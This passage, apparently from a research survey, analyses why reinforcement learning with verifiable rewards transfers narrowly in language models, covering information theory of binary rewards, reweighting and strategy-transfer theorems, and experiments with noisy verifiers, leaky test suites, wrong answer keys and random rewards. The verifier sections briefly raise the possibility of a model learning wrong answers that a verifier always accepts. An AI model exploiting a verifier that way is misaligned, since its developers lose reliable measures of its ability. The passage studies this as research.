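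Lu and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model for 2,500 steps and the smaller ones for 7,500, because the large model was slower to train. The large model's better transfer could come from its size, its higher initial success rate or its shorter run, which left less time to overfit.

In the agent study, WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, while the other three environments score only success or failure. For the 7-billion-parameter model, WebShop training raised scores elsewhere by 4.8 points on average, and BabyAI training lowered them by 3.2. Training on the success-or-failure environments produced gains of 3.1 to 6.7 points. These results do not show whether denser rewards help transfer, hurt it or make no difference, because the five environments also differ in other ways.

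## Theory: what a pass-or-fail score teaches and where the update spreads it

Unlike those comparisons, a mathematical model of training can hold all but one possible cause fixed by assumption. Its conclusions are exact, but they apply to real language models only to the extent that its assumptions do. Some of the theory relevant to transfer is about how much information a score can carry. The rest is about which behaviour an update makes more likely, on the training problems and elsewhere.

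### How much one score can tell the model

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the score of one rollout carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail score therefore carries at most one bit, and only when p = 0.5. At p = 0.01 it carries about 0.08 bits, because nearly every rollout fails and another failure is hardly news.

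GRPO also needs each group to contain both a success and a failure. *Knapsack RL* (2025), a paper on how to divide a sampling budget among problems, gives the probability of this as 1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N for a group of N rollouts. The table applies both formulas.

| Success probability | Bits per rollout | Groups of eight that give any signal | Rollouts needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
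| 0.5 | 1.00 | 99.2% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 57.0% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 7.7% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.8% | 2,995 |

Both formulas are symmetric, so GRPO wastes as many groups on a problem the model solves 99% of the time as on one it solves 1% of the time. The two losses are separate, because a group of eight failures still carries a little information, that the problem is hard, which GRPO discards.

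When a model starts with a low pass rate, most of its RL training happens while the signal is weak. Patel's essay *bits per sample* assumes that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute, so going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as long as going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. On that assumption, RL matches pretraining in information per sample only for a short period near the end, when the model is already fairly good.

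### From few bits to narrow learning

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) uses this kind of count to make an argument about transfer. A model can learn at most about 16 bits from a token of pretraining text, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Late in pretraining the next token is usually easy to guess, so Ord estimates about three bits per token. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives its single pass-or-fail bit, and an agent on a long task may write a million. Ord concludes that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

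Ord notes that these numbers are ceilings, and a model may fall far short of either. Partial credit could raise the ceiling for RL, and a bit about whether the task succeeded may be more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty online comment. Ord still hypothesises that scarce information makes RL's effects narrower, so models will get very good at what they practise but develop fewer unplanned abilities. Ord's supporting example is DeepMind's Atari work, where training on one game usually interfered with learning another.

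The hypothesis may be right, but it doesn't follow from the bit count, which limits how many alternatives the reward can choose between, not how widely the chosen one applies. If a model sometimes works through a calculation and sometimes answers immediately, one bit is enough to specify which habit to keep, and that habit affects every problem with numbers in it. Specifying the correct doses of a thousand drugs would take thousands of bits and help with nothing else. The bit count is therefore a good reason to expect RL to be a poor way of teaching facts, but it gives no reason to expect a model trained on mathematics to get worse at using tools.

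In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small a useful change to a model can be. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 8,523 hard mathematics problems but let only 13 numbers vary, which set the strength of fixed random adjustments to directions already prominent in the model's weights. The whole update fits in 26 bytes (208 bits). It raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion parameters could change. The 13-number update also raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 3.3% to 16.0%.

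A 208-bit update therefore gave about two thirds of the benefit of full training. The share is approximate because the scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from another group's evaluation. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts could have carried up to 5.3 million bits about correctness, about 25,000 times as much, so the ceiling on information probably didn't limit such runs. But all six benchmarks are mathematical, so the experiment shows that a tiny update can help with many problems within one subject, not that it can help with law or planning.

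Morris and colleagues also explain why SFT did worse than RL under the same constraint. With 13 trainable numbers, SFT raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 83%, while RL raised it to 91%. A worked solution contains far more information than a score, but most of it concerns wording and layout, and the parts that matter aren't marked. In RL, features that help are correlated with reward, so their effect accumulates over repeated sampling while the irrelevant variation cancels out.

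*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog essay, makes a similar reply to Ord. According to the essay, imitating a model's own successful rollouts works worse in practice than RL, even though imitation computes a loss on every token and should easily win if the quantity of information decided the matter. RL provides few bits, but they all concern success at the task. The essay accepts that RL could never teach a language from scratch and that it works only when the base model is already close to the desired behaviour. This requirement also weakens the Atari comparison, since those agents had to learn everything from the score.

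The essay agrees with Ord that RL doesn't generalise far, but gives a different reason. It argues that RL improves only the tasks it rewards, and that pretraining looks more general only because ordinary text contains so many kinds of tasks. Unlike Ord's explanation, this one predicts that a better mix of tasks should broaden the gains even if the number of scores stays the same. Cheng and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained Qwen with and without coding problems. Both runs used the same number of rollouts, and so had the same ceiling on information, but the run with coding problems did better at mathematics and planning, though not at tool use. The content of the training problems clearly affected the results, and the bit count doesn't measure that content.

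### Reweighting the base model

Counting bits also leaves open what the model does with them. The usual theoretical starting point is an idealised version of RLVR that maximises reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a single problem, let q(y) be the base model's probability of producing the response y, π(y) the trained model's probability, and R(y) the reward. The objective is

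J(π) = E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ q)

with the average taken over responses from π. KL(π ‖ q) is the average of log(π(y)/q(y)), and β sets the price of moving away. To find the best π, define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by exp(R(y)/β) and rescaling:

π*(y) = q(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives R(y) = β log(π*(y)/q(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

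J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the unique optimum.

When rewards are 0 or 1, every correct response gets the same multiplier, a = exp(1/β), before rescaling. If the base model succeeds with probability Q, the optimum succeeds with probability

aQ / (1 − Q + aQ)

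Training multiplies the odds of success by a. With β = 0.2, a is about 148. A base success rate of 1% becomes 60%, and 25% becomes 98%. One in a million becomes about one in 6,700, but zero stays at zero because multiplying it has no effect.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) derive two further consequences in *The Invisible Leash*. The correct responses keep their relative proportions, since all of them get the same multiplier. And pass@k cannot fall for any k, because the probability of success on each problem stays the same or rises. This reweighting therefore accounts for "RL only sharpens" but not for the losses of coverage that Yue and colleagues measured. Those losses must come from something the derivation leaves out, and the obvious candidate is interaction between problems. The derivation assumes that the model can change its behaviour on one problem without affecting the others.

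The formula by itself doesn't predict transfer, because it gives the best response distribution only for problems that appear in training. The objective includes no reward for other problems, so changing the model's responses to them would not raise its value.

### Why very rare behaves like absent

The claim that RL cannot create what has probability zero is true, but it rules out almost nothing for ordinary language models, because their output layer gives every token a positive probability. Every finite text therefore has a positive probability too, unless the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens.

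Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, try to extend the limit to tiny probabilities. They prove that the improvement on a problem is at most (a − 1) times the base success rate, and that the base success rate can shrink exponentially as the required response gets longer. The bound is correct, but it is restrictive only if a is moderate. Morris and colleagues trained their multi-benchmark models with β = 0.001, which makes a equal to e^1000, a number with 435 digits. With a that large, the optimum given by the formula would turn almost any positive success rate into near-certainty, but real training never reaches this optimum. The practical obstacle is that the model has to produce a correct response before the algorithm can reinforce it.

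*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) separates these two limits for training on a stored set of rollouts from the base model. If no stored rollout contains the right answer, even a perfect optimiser cannot recover it. "Training for longer" can mean making more passes through the same rollouts, which improves the fit to them, or drawing new samples, which is the only way to get another chance at the missing answer.

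The same limit affects anyone testing what a base model can do. Wu and colleagues sampled a 1.5-billion-parameter base model on a set of dice puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks. The model solved none of the puzzles with four attempts at each, 48% with 1,024 attempts, and all of them with 8,192. Researchers who stopped at 1,024 could easily have concluded that about half the puzzles were beyond the model. The version trained with RL solved 18% on the first attempt and all of them within 32.

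In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) show that the number of scored attempts needed in their model of training grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the base model's probability of the correct response. For a response of N tokens with k options at each position, a base model that does no better than chance has α = 1/k^N, so the number of attempts grows exponentially with length. They prove that no other algorithm limited to outcome rewards can do much better in the worst case, a limit they call the base model barrier.

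A process reward removes the exponential growth. If a checker confirms each token before the model generates the next, the training required grows roughly with N times k. For 20 choices between two options, this reduces the requirement from about a million to 40, ignoring factors common to both. This is the clearest theoretical case for blaming a sparse reward, since the base model and the task are the same in both calculations. However, the assumptions are severe. Each problem has exactly one correct response, while a real mathematics problem has many correct derivations, and training changes only the last layer of the model. The lower bound also applies to the hardest case that fits the assumptions, and typical tasks may be much easier.

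A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity* uses almost the same arithmetic to argue for optimism. If a task needs 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts, which is too rare to find by sampling. If training on shorter tasks raised the reliability of each step to 99%, the model would complete the long task 82% of the time without having learned any new step. Another commenter replied that such gains soon reach a ceiling, although that ceiling may be exponentially higher than the starting point.

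The example explains how sharpening could produce impressive transfer to harder versions of a task, but it assumes that reliability gained on short tasks carries over to the same step inside a long one. A theory of transfer has to explain when that happens, which is the difficult part.

### How a change in strategy reaches a new problem

Cheng and colleagues give the most explicit account, a two-step model in which a language model chooses a strategy and then carries it out. The probability of a response to a problem x is π(z | x) · π(y | x, z), where z is the strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification, and y is the answer. All problems share a fixed set of strategies. Training changes how strongly each strategy responds to the model's internal representation of a problem, but not the representation itself.

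They motivate the model with an analysis of 240 questions from six benchmarks, with 16 responses each from Qwen before and after RL on mathematics. Another language model described the strategy, or "route", in each response, then grouped matching routes without being told which model had written them. The average number of distinct routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78).

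After RL, 12.7% of responses used an approach that appeared in none of the 16 base responses to the same question. One programming task was to find places where one pattern occurs near another. All 16 base responses compared the positions pair by pair, while 11 of the 16 RL responses used a faster binary search. This is weak evidence that RL produced new approaches. An approach that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses, and a second batch of base responses would also contain some approaches missing from the first.

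The transfer theorem describes what happens to a problem x′ that was not in training. After t units of training, the probability of strategy z is proportional to

π₀(z | x′) × ∏ᵢ [πₜ(z | xᵢ) / π₀(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ)

Here π₀ is the base model, the product runs over the training problems xᵢ, and c measures the overlap between the model's representations of the new problem and the training problem. This overlap sets how strongly the change in preferences from each training problem carries over to the new one, and if it is zero, nothing carries over.

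Suppose the base model chooses strategy A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, both on a single training problem and on a new one. A and B solve the training problem, and RL raises their combined probability there from 0.8 to 0.98 without changing the ratio between them. If the overlap is 1, the same shift appears on the new problem, and C falls from 0.2 to 0.02. If the overlap is 0.5, C falls to about 0.07.

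If training continues until it converges and the KL penalty is close to zero, the formula becomes simpler. Only the strategies with the most support from training survive, where support means the number of training problems a strategy solves, weighted by overlap. The chance of choosing a strategy that is valid on the new problem is then

π₀(favoured in training and valid here) / π₀(favoured in training)

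With A and B as the favoured strategies, the denominator is 0.8. The outcome for the new problem depends on which strategies work there.

| Strategies valid on the new problem | Chance of a valid strategy before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 / 0.8 = 0 |

The same training run helps with one problem and harms another, although the base model was equally likely to choose a valid strategy for both. In the last row, the model loses an ability it had even though every score it received was correct, so transfer can fail without a faulty reward or a missing skill. A different set of training problems could prevent the loss, for example one that includes problems only C can solve. Pang and Wang did something close to this with their string functions.

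The theorem also implies that any positive overlap, however small, leads to the same final result when there is one training problem. Similarity affects only how fast the shift happens. A short run would then mainly affect the problems most like the training set, and a longer one would spread the same preferences to less similar problems, for better or worse. On this account, optimisation and training length are compatible explanations, since length controls how far the optimiser's preference spreads.

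The final limit seems too extreme for real models. When training problems differ in their overlap with the new one, two strategies will rarely have exactly equal support unless they solve the same training problems. The limit would then usually leave a single strategy, but the measured average is still 2.66. The formula for unfinished training probably describes runs of 200 steps better.

Other assumptions matter more for transfer. The theorem requires the representations of the training problems to be independent of one another, which is implausible for 48,000 mathematics problems. To get from strategies to scores, Cheng and colleagues also assume that RL doesn't change how well the model executes a strategy on the new problem. This excludes better execution, a plausible form of transfer given that Lu and colleagues found that RL reduced errors of derivation and arithmetic. And since the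 list of strategies is fixed from the start, the theory cannot show whether RL adds to it. It does show that a gain or loss of coverage doesn't prove that the list has changed. Coverage at N attempts depends mostly on problems with a success rate near 1/N, and a modest shift in preferences among existing strategies can move those problems above or below that rate.

### Pretraining biases and the price of accuracy

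Ni and colleagues make the stronger claim that GRPO sharpens biases from pretraining and improves performance on an unfamiliar task only when pretraining has already prepared the model for that kind of task. The claim fits their measurements on ordinary models. GRPO added 31.2 points to Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 but only 5.2 on PharmDB, a test about drugs. Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 points on MATH-500 and 16.7 on PharmDB.

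Their theorem is the reweighting result above, which assumes an exact optimum, a correct binary reward and a separate solution for each problem. It therefore cannot establish the claim about unfamiliar tasks, which depends on their experiments. They trained transformers of about 45 million parameters from scratch on strings of characters. The operations included replacing each character according to a fixed map and rotating the string by one place. They pretrained each model on 67 million examples, then trained it on 2,000 examples with SFT and 1,000 with GRPO. Because they controlled the pretraining data, they knew exactly which tasks each model had been trained on.

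Models that had seen only one and two replacement steps scored 0% on three steps, and GRPO didn't help. Once three-step examples made up between 2.5% and 33.3% of the pretraining data, GRPO added between 8 and 39 points. Practice on two-step problems then helped with three steps, while practice on one-step problems did not. Similarly, models that had seen each operation only alone failed completely at combining the two, before and after GRPO. When combinations made up 2.5% of pretraining, the base model already got 75% right, and GRPO added up to 10 points. When an unfamiliar alphabet replaced the characters, GRPO on the original alphabet even lowered scores on the new one.

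One result doesn't fit the simple claim that GRPO needs pretraining exposure to a skill. Models pretrained on two- and three-step problems scored 0% on single-step problems, yet GRPO on single-step problems raised the score by about six points. Ni and colleagues reasonably explain that one step is a component of two. But if the reward was all-or-nothing, GRPO could only have learned from successes, so the true success rate must have been above the measured 0%. The same may be true of the other experiments that measured 0%. A run of 1,000 examples is also short, and the longer runs of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues often learned a skill that their shorter ones had missed. The pretraining experiments show convincingly that exposure makes GRPO far more effective, but not that it is strictly necessary.

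Gains in coverage such as those on BoxNet do not refute the theory either, since reweighting can amplify a success rate that was tiny but positive. The same explanation could be given for any such gain, which makes the theorem nearly untestable.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) addresses the losses of coverage that simple reweighting cannot produce. In its model, the policy is one set of probabilities over strategies, shared by all problems. RL multiplies each strategy's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the strategy's average success. Because the probabilities must add up to one, raising some lowers others.

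An example shows how this can raise accuracy and lower coverage. Suppose 70% of problems are geometry, which only strategy A solves, and 30% are counting, which only strategy B solves. The base model uses A 60% of the time and B 40%. Its pass@1 is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%, and its pass@10 is 99.8%. If RL moves the model to 90% A and 10% B, pass@1 rises to 66%, but pass@10 falls to 89.5%, because all ten attempts at a counting problem now often use A.

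Liu proves that any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem, if each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. To prove that the base model overtakes the trained one at large k, Liu also assumes that the problems on which the base model does worst can be solved only by strategies with below-average success.

One of Liu's counterexamples shows why the strategies need to be exclusive. Each of three strategies is the best on one of three problems, but the third solves every problem at least 96% of the time. Switching from a mixture of the other two to the third raises average accuracy by 17 points without lowering accuracy on any problem. A broadly competent method therefore provides the free lunch that the title denies, and finding such methods is roughly what people hope RL will do.

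An even more important assumption is that the policy's choice doesn't depend on the problem. A real model can learn to use A for geometry and B for counting, which would raise both pass@1 and pass@10 to 100% in the example above. Cheng and colleagues let the choice depend on the problem, so their theory allows accuracy and coverage to rise together. Liu also proves that coverage cannot fall if every problem has its own independent policy and training follows the exact gradient. Together, these results trace the loss of coverage to what the policy shares between problems. Experiments are needed to measure how much real models share, and between which problems.

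Qwen's gains in both pass@1 and pass@k on BoxNet contradict the paper's title, "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price", if one reads it as a claim about all models. They don't contradict the theorem, because nobody has shown that its conditions hold there, and the predicted reversal may appear only at a larger k than was tested. ProRL's results on a hard graph-colouring task raise the same difficulty. Wu and colleagues found that RL raised accuracy from 12% to 96%, and that the base model caught up only at 2,048 attempts, when both models solved every problem. Any loss in pass@k must therefore have occurred on other problems.

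There is some sign of that across their whole evaluation. Out of 3,404 questions, a later ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved and failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Losses outnumbered gains in all eight model comparisons, though by only a handful of questions for several of the larger models. Liu adds one published set of curves. On Omni-MATH, a GRPO-trained Qwen model led its base by 14.9 points at k = 1 and trailed it by 0.8 at k = 256. On MATH-500, the base model was still behind at k = 256. The same data include a method that encourages varied answers and beats ordinary GRPO at every k measured. Liu explains this by saying that GRPO had not reached the best available trade-off. That may well be true, but it also means the theory can be made to fit after the fact when both measures improve.

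A real test would need success rates for individual problems and independent evidence that some of those problems can be solved by only one strategy. Without that evidence, the theorem describes one way RL could lose coverage with a perfect verifier. An imperfect verifier adds another mechanism, because the same reweighting then favours whatever it wrongly accepts.

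## Experiments that corrupt the reward

Verifiers make mistakes. An answer checker may reject 1/2 because the key lists 0.5, and a short test suite may pass a program that fails on untested inputs. If such mistakes cause weak transfer, adding more of them should make transfer weaker, and removing them should improve it. Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, but these experiments mostly test the trained model on new problems of the type it trained on. The results show how wrong rewards affect learning in general, and only occasionally how they affect transfer.

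### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

A false positive is a wrong rollout that earns a reward, and a false negative is a correct rollout that doesn't. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how much of each GRPO can tolerate. Let FP be the share of wrong rollouts that the verifier accepts and FN the share of correct rollouts that it rejects. A correct rollout then earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

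J = (1 − FN) − FP

or the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A perfect verifier has J = 1, a coin toss has J = 0, and a verifier that prefers wrong answers has a negative J.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, the advantage of a correct rollout exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ on average. If s is the model's success rate on a problem and η the learning rate, training changes s at the rate

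ds/dt = η · (J/σ) · s²(1 − s)²

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the model gets better or worse, and the size of J affects only how fast it does so.

A verifier that rejects 10% of correct rollouts and accepts 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.7. If the model solves a problem 25% of the time, 250 of 1,000 rollouts are correct. The verifier rewards 225 of those and 150 of the 750 wrong ones, so two in five rewards go to wrong answers. The average reward is 0.375, σ is 0.48, and the gap in advantage between correct and wrong rollouts is about 1.45, compared with 2.31 for a perfect verifier. Learning starts at about 63% of its normal speed, but in the right direction, because a correct rollout is still 4.5 times as likely to earn a reward as a wrong one. A verifier that accepted 40% of correct rollouts and 60% of wrong ones would have J = −0.2, and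 the model would get steadily worse.

Rad and colleagues tested this by flipping rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Even when J is positive, slower learning lowers the final accuracy if training ends before the model catches up. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, lists the scores from these runs. The model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

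The formula explains why false positives do more harm here. At a success rate of 10% and J = 0.3, the gap in advantage is 1.76 if every error is a false negative and 0.68 if every error is a false positive, because false positives increase σ. Late in training, false negatives become the bigger problem because they make the remaining error rate shrink in proportion to 1/t rather than 1/t², where t is training time. Halving the error rate then takes twice as much training in total, instead of about 1.4 times as much.

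Common verifiers look safe by this measure. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives J ≈ 0.90. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives J ≈ 0.50. But the theory assumes that the verifier's chance of error depends only on whether the rollout is correct. If the model being trained learns to produce a kind of wrong answer that the verifier always accepts, FP rises during training and J can turn negative.

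### Random flips and wrong answer keys

Two papers from spring 2026 appear to contradict each other. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and tested it on 90 others, scoring each program mainly by the share of three unit tests it passed. During training, they inverted every test result for randomly chosen groups of rollouts, making a new random choice each time a problem came up. Training without inverted results raised the score from 48.7% to 89.0%. The final score was within one point of that with up to 20% of groups inverted, about two points lower with 30%, and substantially lower with 40%. The smaller effects are within the range of uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

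Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems with wrong answer keys. The model itself generated the wrong answers, so they were mistakes it was likely to make. When every key was wrong, accuracy ended 9.0 points lower than with correct keys on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another American competition. The average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 with 100%. Several variants of GRPO designed to cope with noise did no better than the standard version.

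Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two papers by distinguishing two types of error. Random flips average out. If the software inverts a group's rewards with probability p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one, so at 30% the signal keeps its direction and 40% of its size. A wrong answer key makes the same error every time, so on that problem the correct answer never earns a reward, while any rollout that matches the key does. If 30% of the wrong rollouts match it, J for that problem is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, however many other problems have correct keys.

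This explains part of the disagreement, but the results differ less than the titles suggest. At 10% noise, the reported losses are 0.6 and 1.5 points, a difference well within the uncertainty. At 50% the order reverses, so consistent errors are not always worse than random ones. Inverting half the groups makes J zero and leaves almost nothing to learn from. With wrong keys on half the problems, however, Zhu and Kang's model finished only a little over three points below clean training on MATH-500, because it could still learn from the correct keys on the other half.

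The result with 100% wrong keys is also a problem for the theory, which predicts that accuracy should collapse because J is never positive. Zhu and Kang's model still beat its base model on single attempts, and did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, however, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did see accuracy collapse rapidly when they inverted every reward on arithmetic problems.

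This is probably because the theory treats each problem separately. Learning to finish a solution and box the answer helps on every problem, while learning a wrong answer to one problem is no use on another. The traits that the rewarded rollouts share are what carry over from a faulty reward, and these may be harmless even if every rollout is wrong.

Training on wrong answer keys reduced coverage. At every k above 1, the model trained on them solved fewer problems than its base model, by up to 6.1 points, while the model trained on clean keys solved more. Some of the drops in coverage that other studies attribute to RL itself might therefore come from errors in the training labels.

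Errors with the same J can also lower scores by different amounts. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the rewards for 10% of groups, Qwen3 8B's best score was 89.1%, against 90.0% with clean rewards. Inverting 10% of individual rollouts gave 86.4%, and inverting 10% of individual test results gave 85.4%, though from only two runs each. The difference probably comes from groups in which every rollout deserves the same score. Inverting the whole group leaves its rewards equal, so the model still learns nothing from it. Inverting rollouts one at a time creates false differences in 57% of such groups of eight, and GRPO then trains on those differences.

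The effect of corrupted rewards also depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4.

Naturally occurring errors are usually not random. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Across five base models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted their results. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each result comes from a single run, and the verifiers differed in both the number and the type of their errors, but the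 smaller verifier lowered the score far more than random flips did at any moderate rate.

Reward errors of the usual size therefore seem to lower scores by a few points, and sometimes by many more, on problems like those in training. Errors as rare as those in Hu and colleagues' training runs would probably account for only a small in-domain drop, unless they consistently rewarded a habit that hurts performance in other domains.

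### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Injected errors may not resemble the ones that verifiers make in normal use. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two existing sets of tests and preregistered the main analyses, fixing them before the data existed. Each MBPP problem comes with about three tests, and the MBPP+ project adds about 105 more. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems for 400 steps, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with the additional tests, keeping everything else the same.

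The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the stricter tests, but this made almost no difference to ability. On 292 held-out problems, models trained with the stricter tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Two other small models gave similar results. The held-out set included 164 problems from HumanEval+, which Zhang treats as out-of-distribution. Scores on those problems rose by 1.6 to 1.7 points under both rewards.

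There were enough false positives to matter in principle. In 11.9% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, all the passing programs were false positives, so the whole positive update went to programs that the stricter tests rejected. But the wrong programs had little in common. In the problem with the most confirmed errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, which left no single mistake for training to reinforce. The untrained models already made the same kinds of error, and the share of false positives didn't grow, even in runs extended to 800 steps.

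The result is good evidence that a test suite can pass some wrong programs without harming a small model in a short run, but it is weaker evidence about transfer. Training raised the held-out scores by only about two points, so an effect at the upper bound of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain. HumanEval+ also consists of short Python exercises, like MBPP, so it tests transfer only to similar problems. The stricter tests were imperfect too. When Zhang audited the 2,821 rewarded false positives, only 47.6% were definitely wrong programs, and many of the rest had failed because of defects in the additional tests.

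### Random rewards that raised scores

If errors in the reward do limited damage, the reward may matter less than it seems. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with several rewards, including one decided by a coin toss. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Rollouts that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
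|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a supposedly wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with any boxed answer | 13.8 |

The coin toss is the most puzzling case because it has J = 0, so its updates should cancel out on average, yet it produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The result for supposedly wrong answers is less puzzling, because Zhu and Kang later found that at least 16.4% of them were right. Unlike random rewards, random answer keys reduced accuracy below the base model's when Zhu and Kang gave each problem a random whole number as its key. This is probably because the few rollouts that earned a reward happened to give an absurd answer.

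Random rewards did little for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, every reward except the correct one changed its score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the way GRPO clips updates. Once a token's probability has risen by a set proportion, usually 20%, GRPO ignores further pushes upwards but still applies pushes downwards. It does the opposite once the probability has fallen by that proportion. With random rewards, this pulls probabilities back towards their old values. But a token with probability 0.85 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02. It can only reach its lower limit, where the remaining pushes are upwards, so likely tokens tend to become likelier. A token at 0.5 has limits at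 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly balance.

On this account, random rewards strengthen the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, results became more erratic, with little or no gain on average.

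More frequent use of code can't fully explain the improvement, though. If those two accuracies stayed the same, raising the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% would lift overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%. Even if every answer used code, overall accuracy would rise only to 60.9%, which is about half the observed gain. The model must also have become more accurate on answers with code, answers without it, or both.

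Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, presented at ICLR 2026. They derive an upper bound on the bias from clipping and conclude that it is too small to act as a learning signal, although clipping does make the model's outputs less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and QwQ, a reasoning model related to Qwen. The bound is a weaker objection than it looks, because a consistent bias adds up over many updates while random changes partly cancel. A bias one twentieth the size of the typical random change per update would match the accumulated random change after about 400 updates. The gains in other models are a problem for any explanation that depends on habits peculiar to Qwen, but not for clipping itself.

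**Contamination.** Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue that Qwen's training data included MATH-500, and their evidence is very strong. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete questions. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none of the questions.

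To test whether memory caused the gains, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps of calculation. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily on these, while random rewards gave unstable or marginal gains. They combine this result with the clipping account, in which a memorised solution's tokens are already likely and clipping makes them likelier. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards switch the model towards retrieving stored answers. But the arithmetic problems differed in more than the absence of contamination. They needed long decimal answers, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close ones, and the task had no equivalent of the code habit.

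More recent evidence shows that random rewards can help on problems no model has seen. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic word problems. At one early mid-training checkpoint, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached 59% or more. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Contamination is therefore not necessary for a gain, though it remains a good explanation for why Qwen gained so much more on MATH-500 than on AIME 2025.

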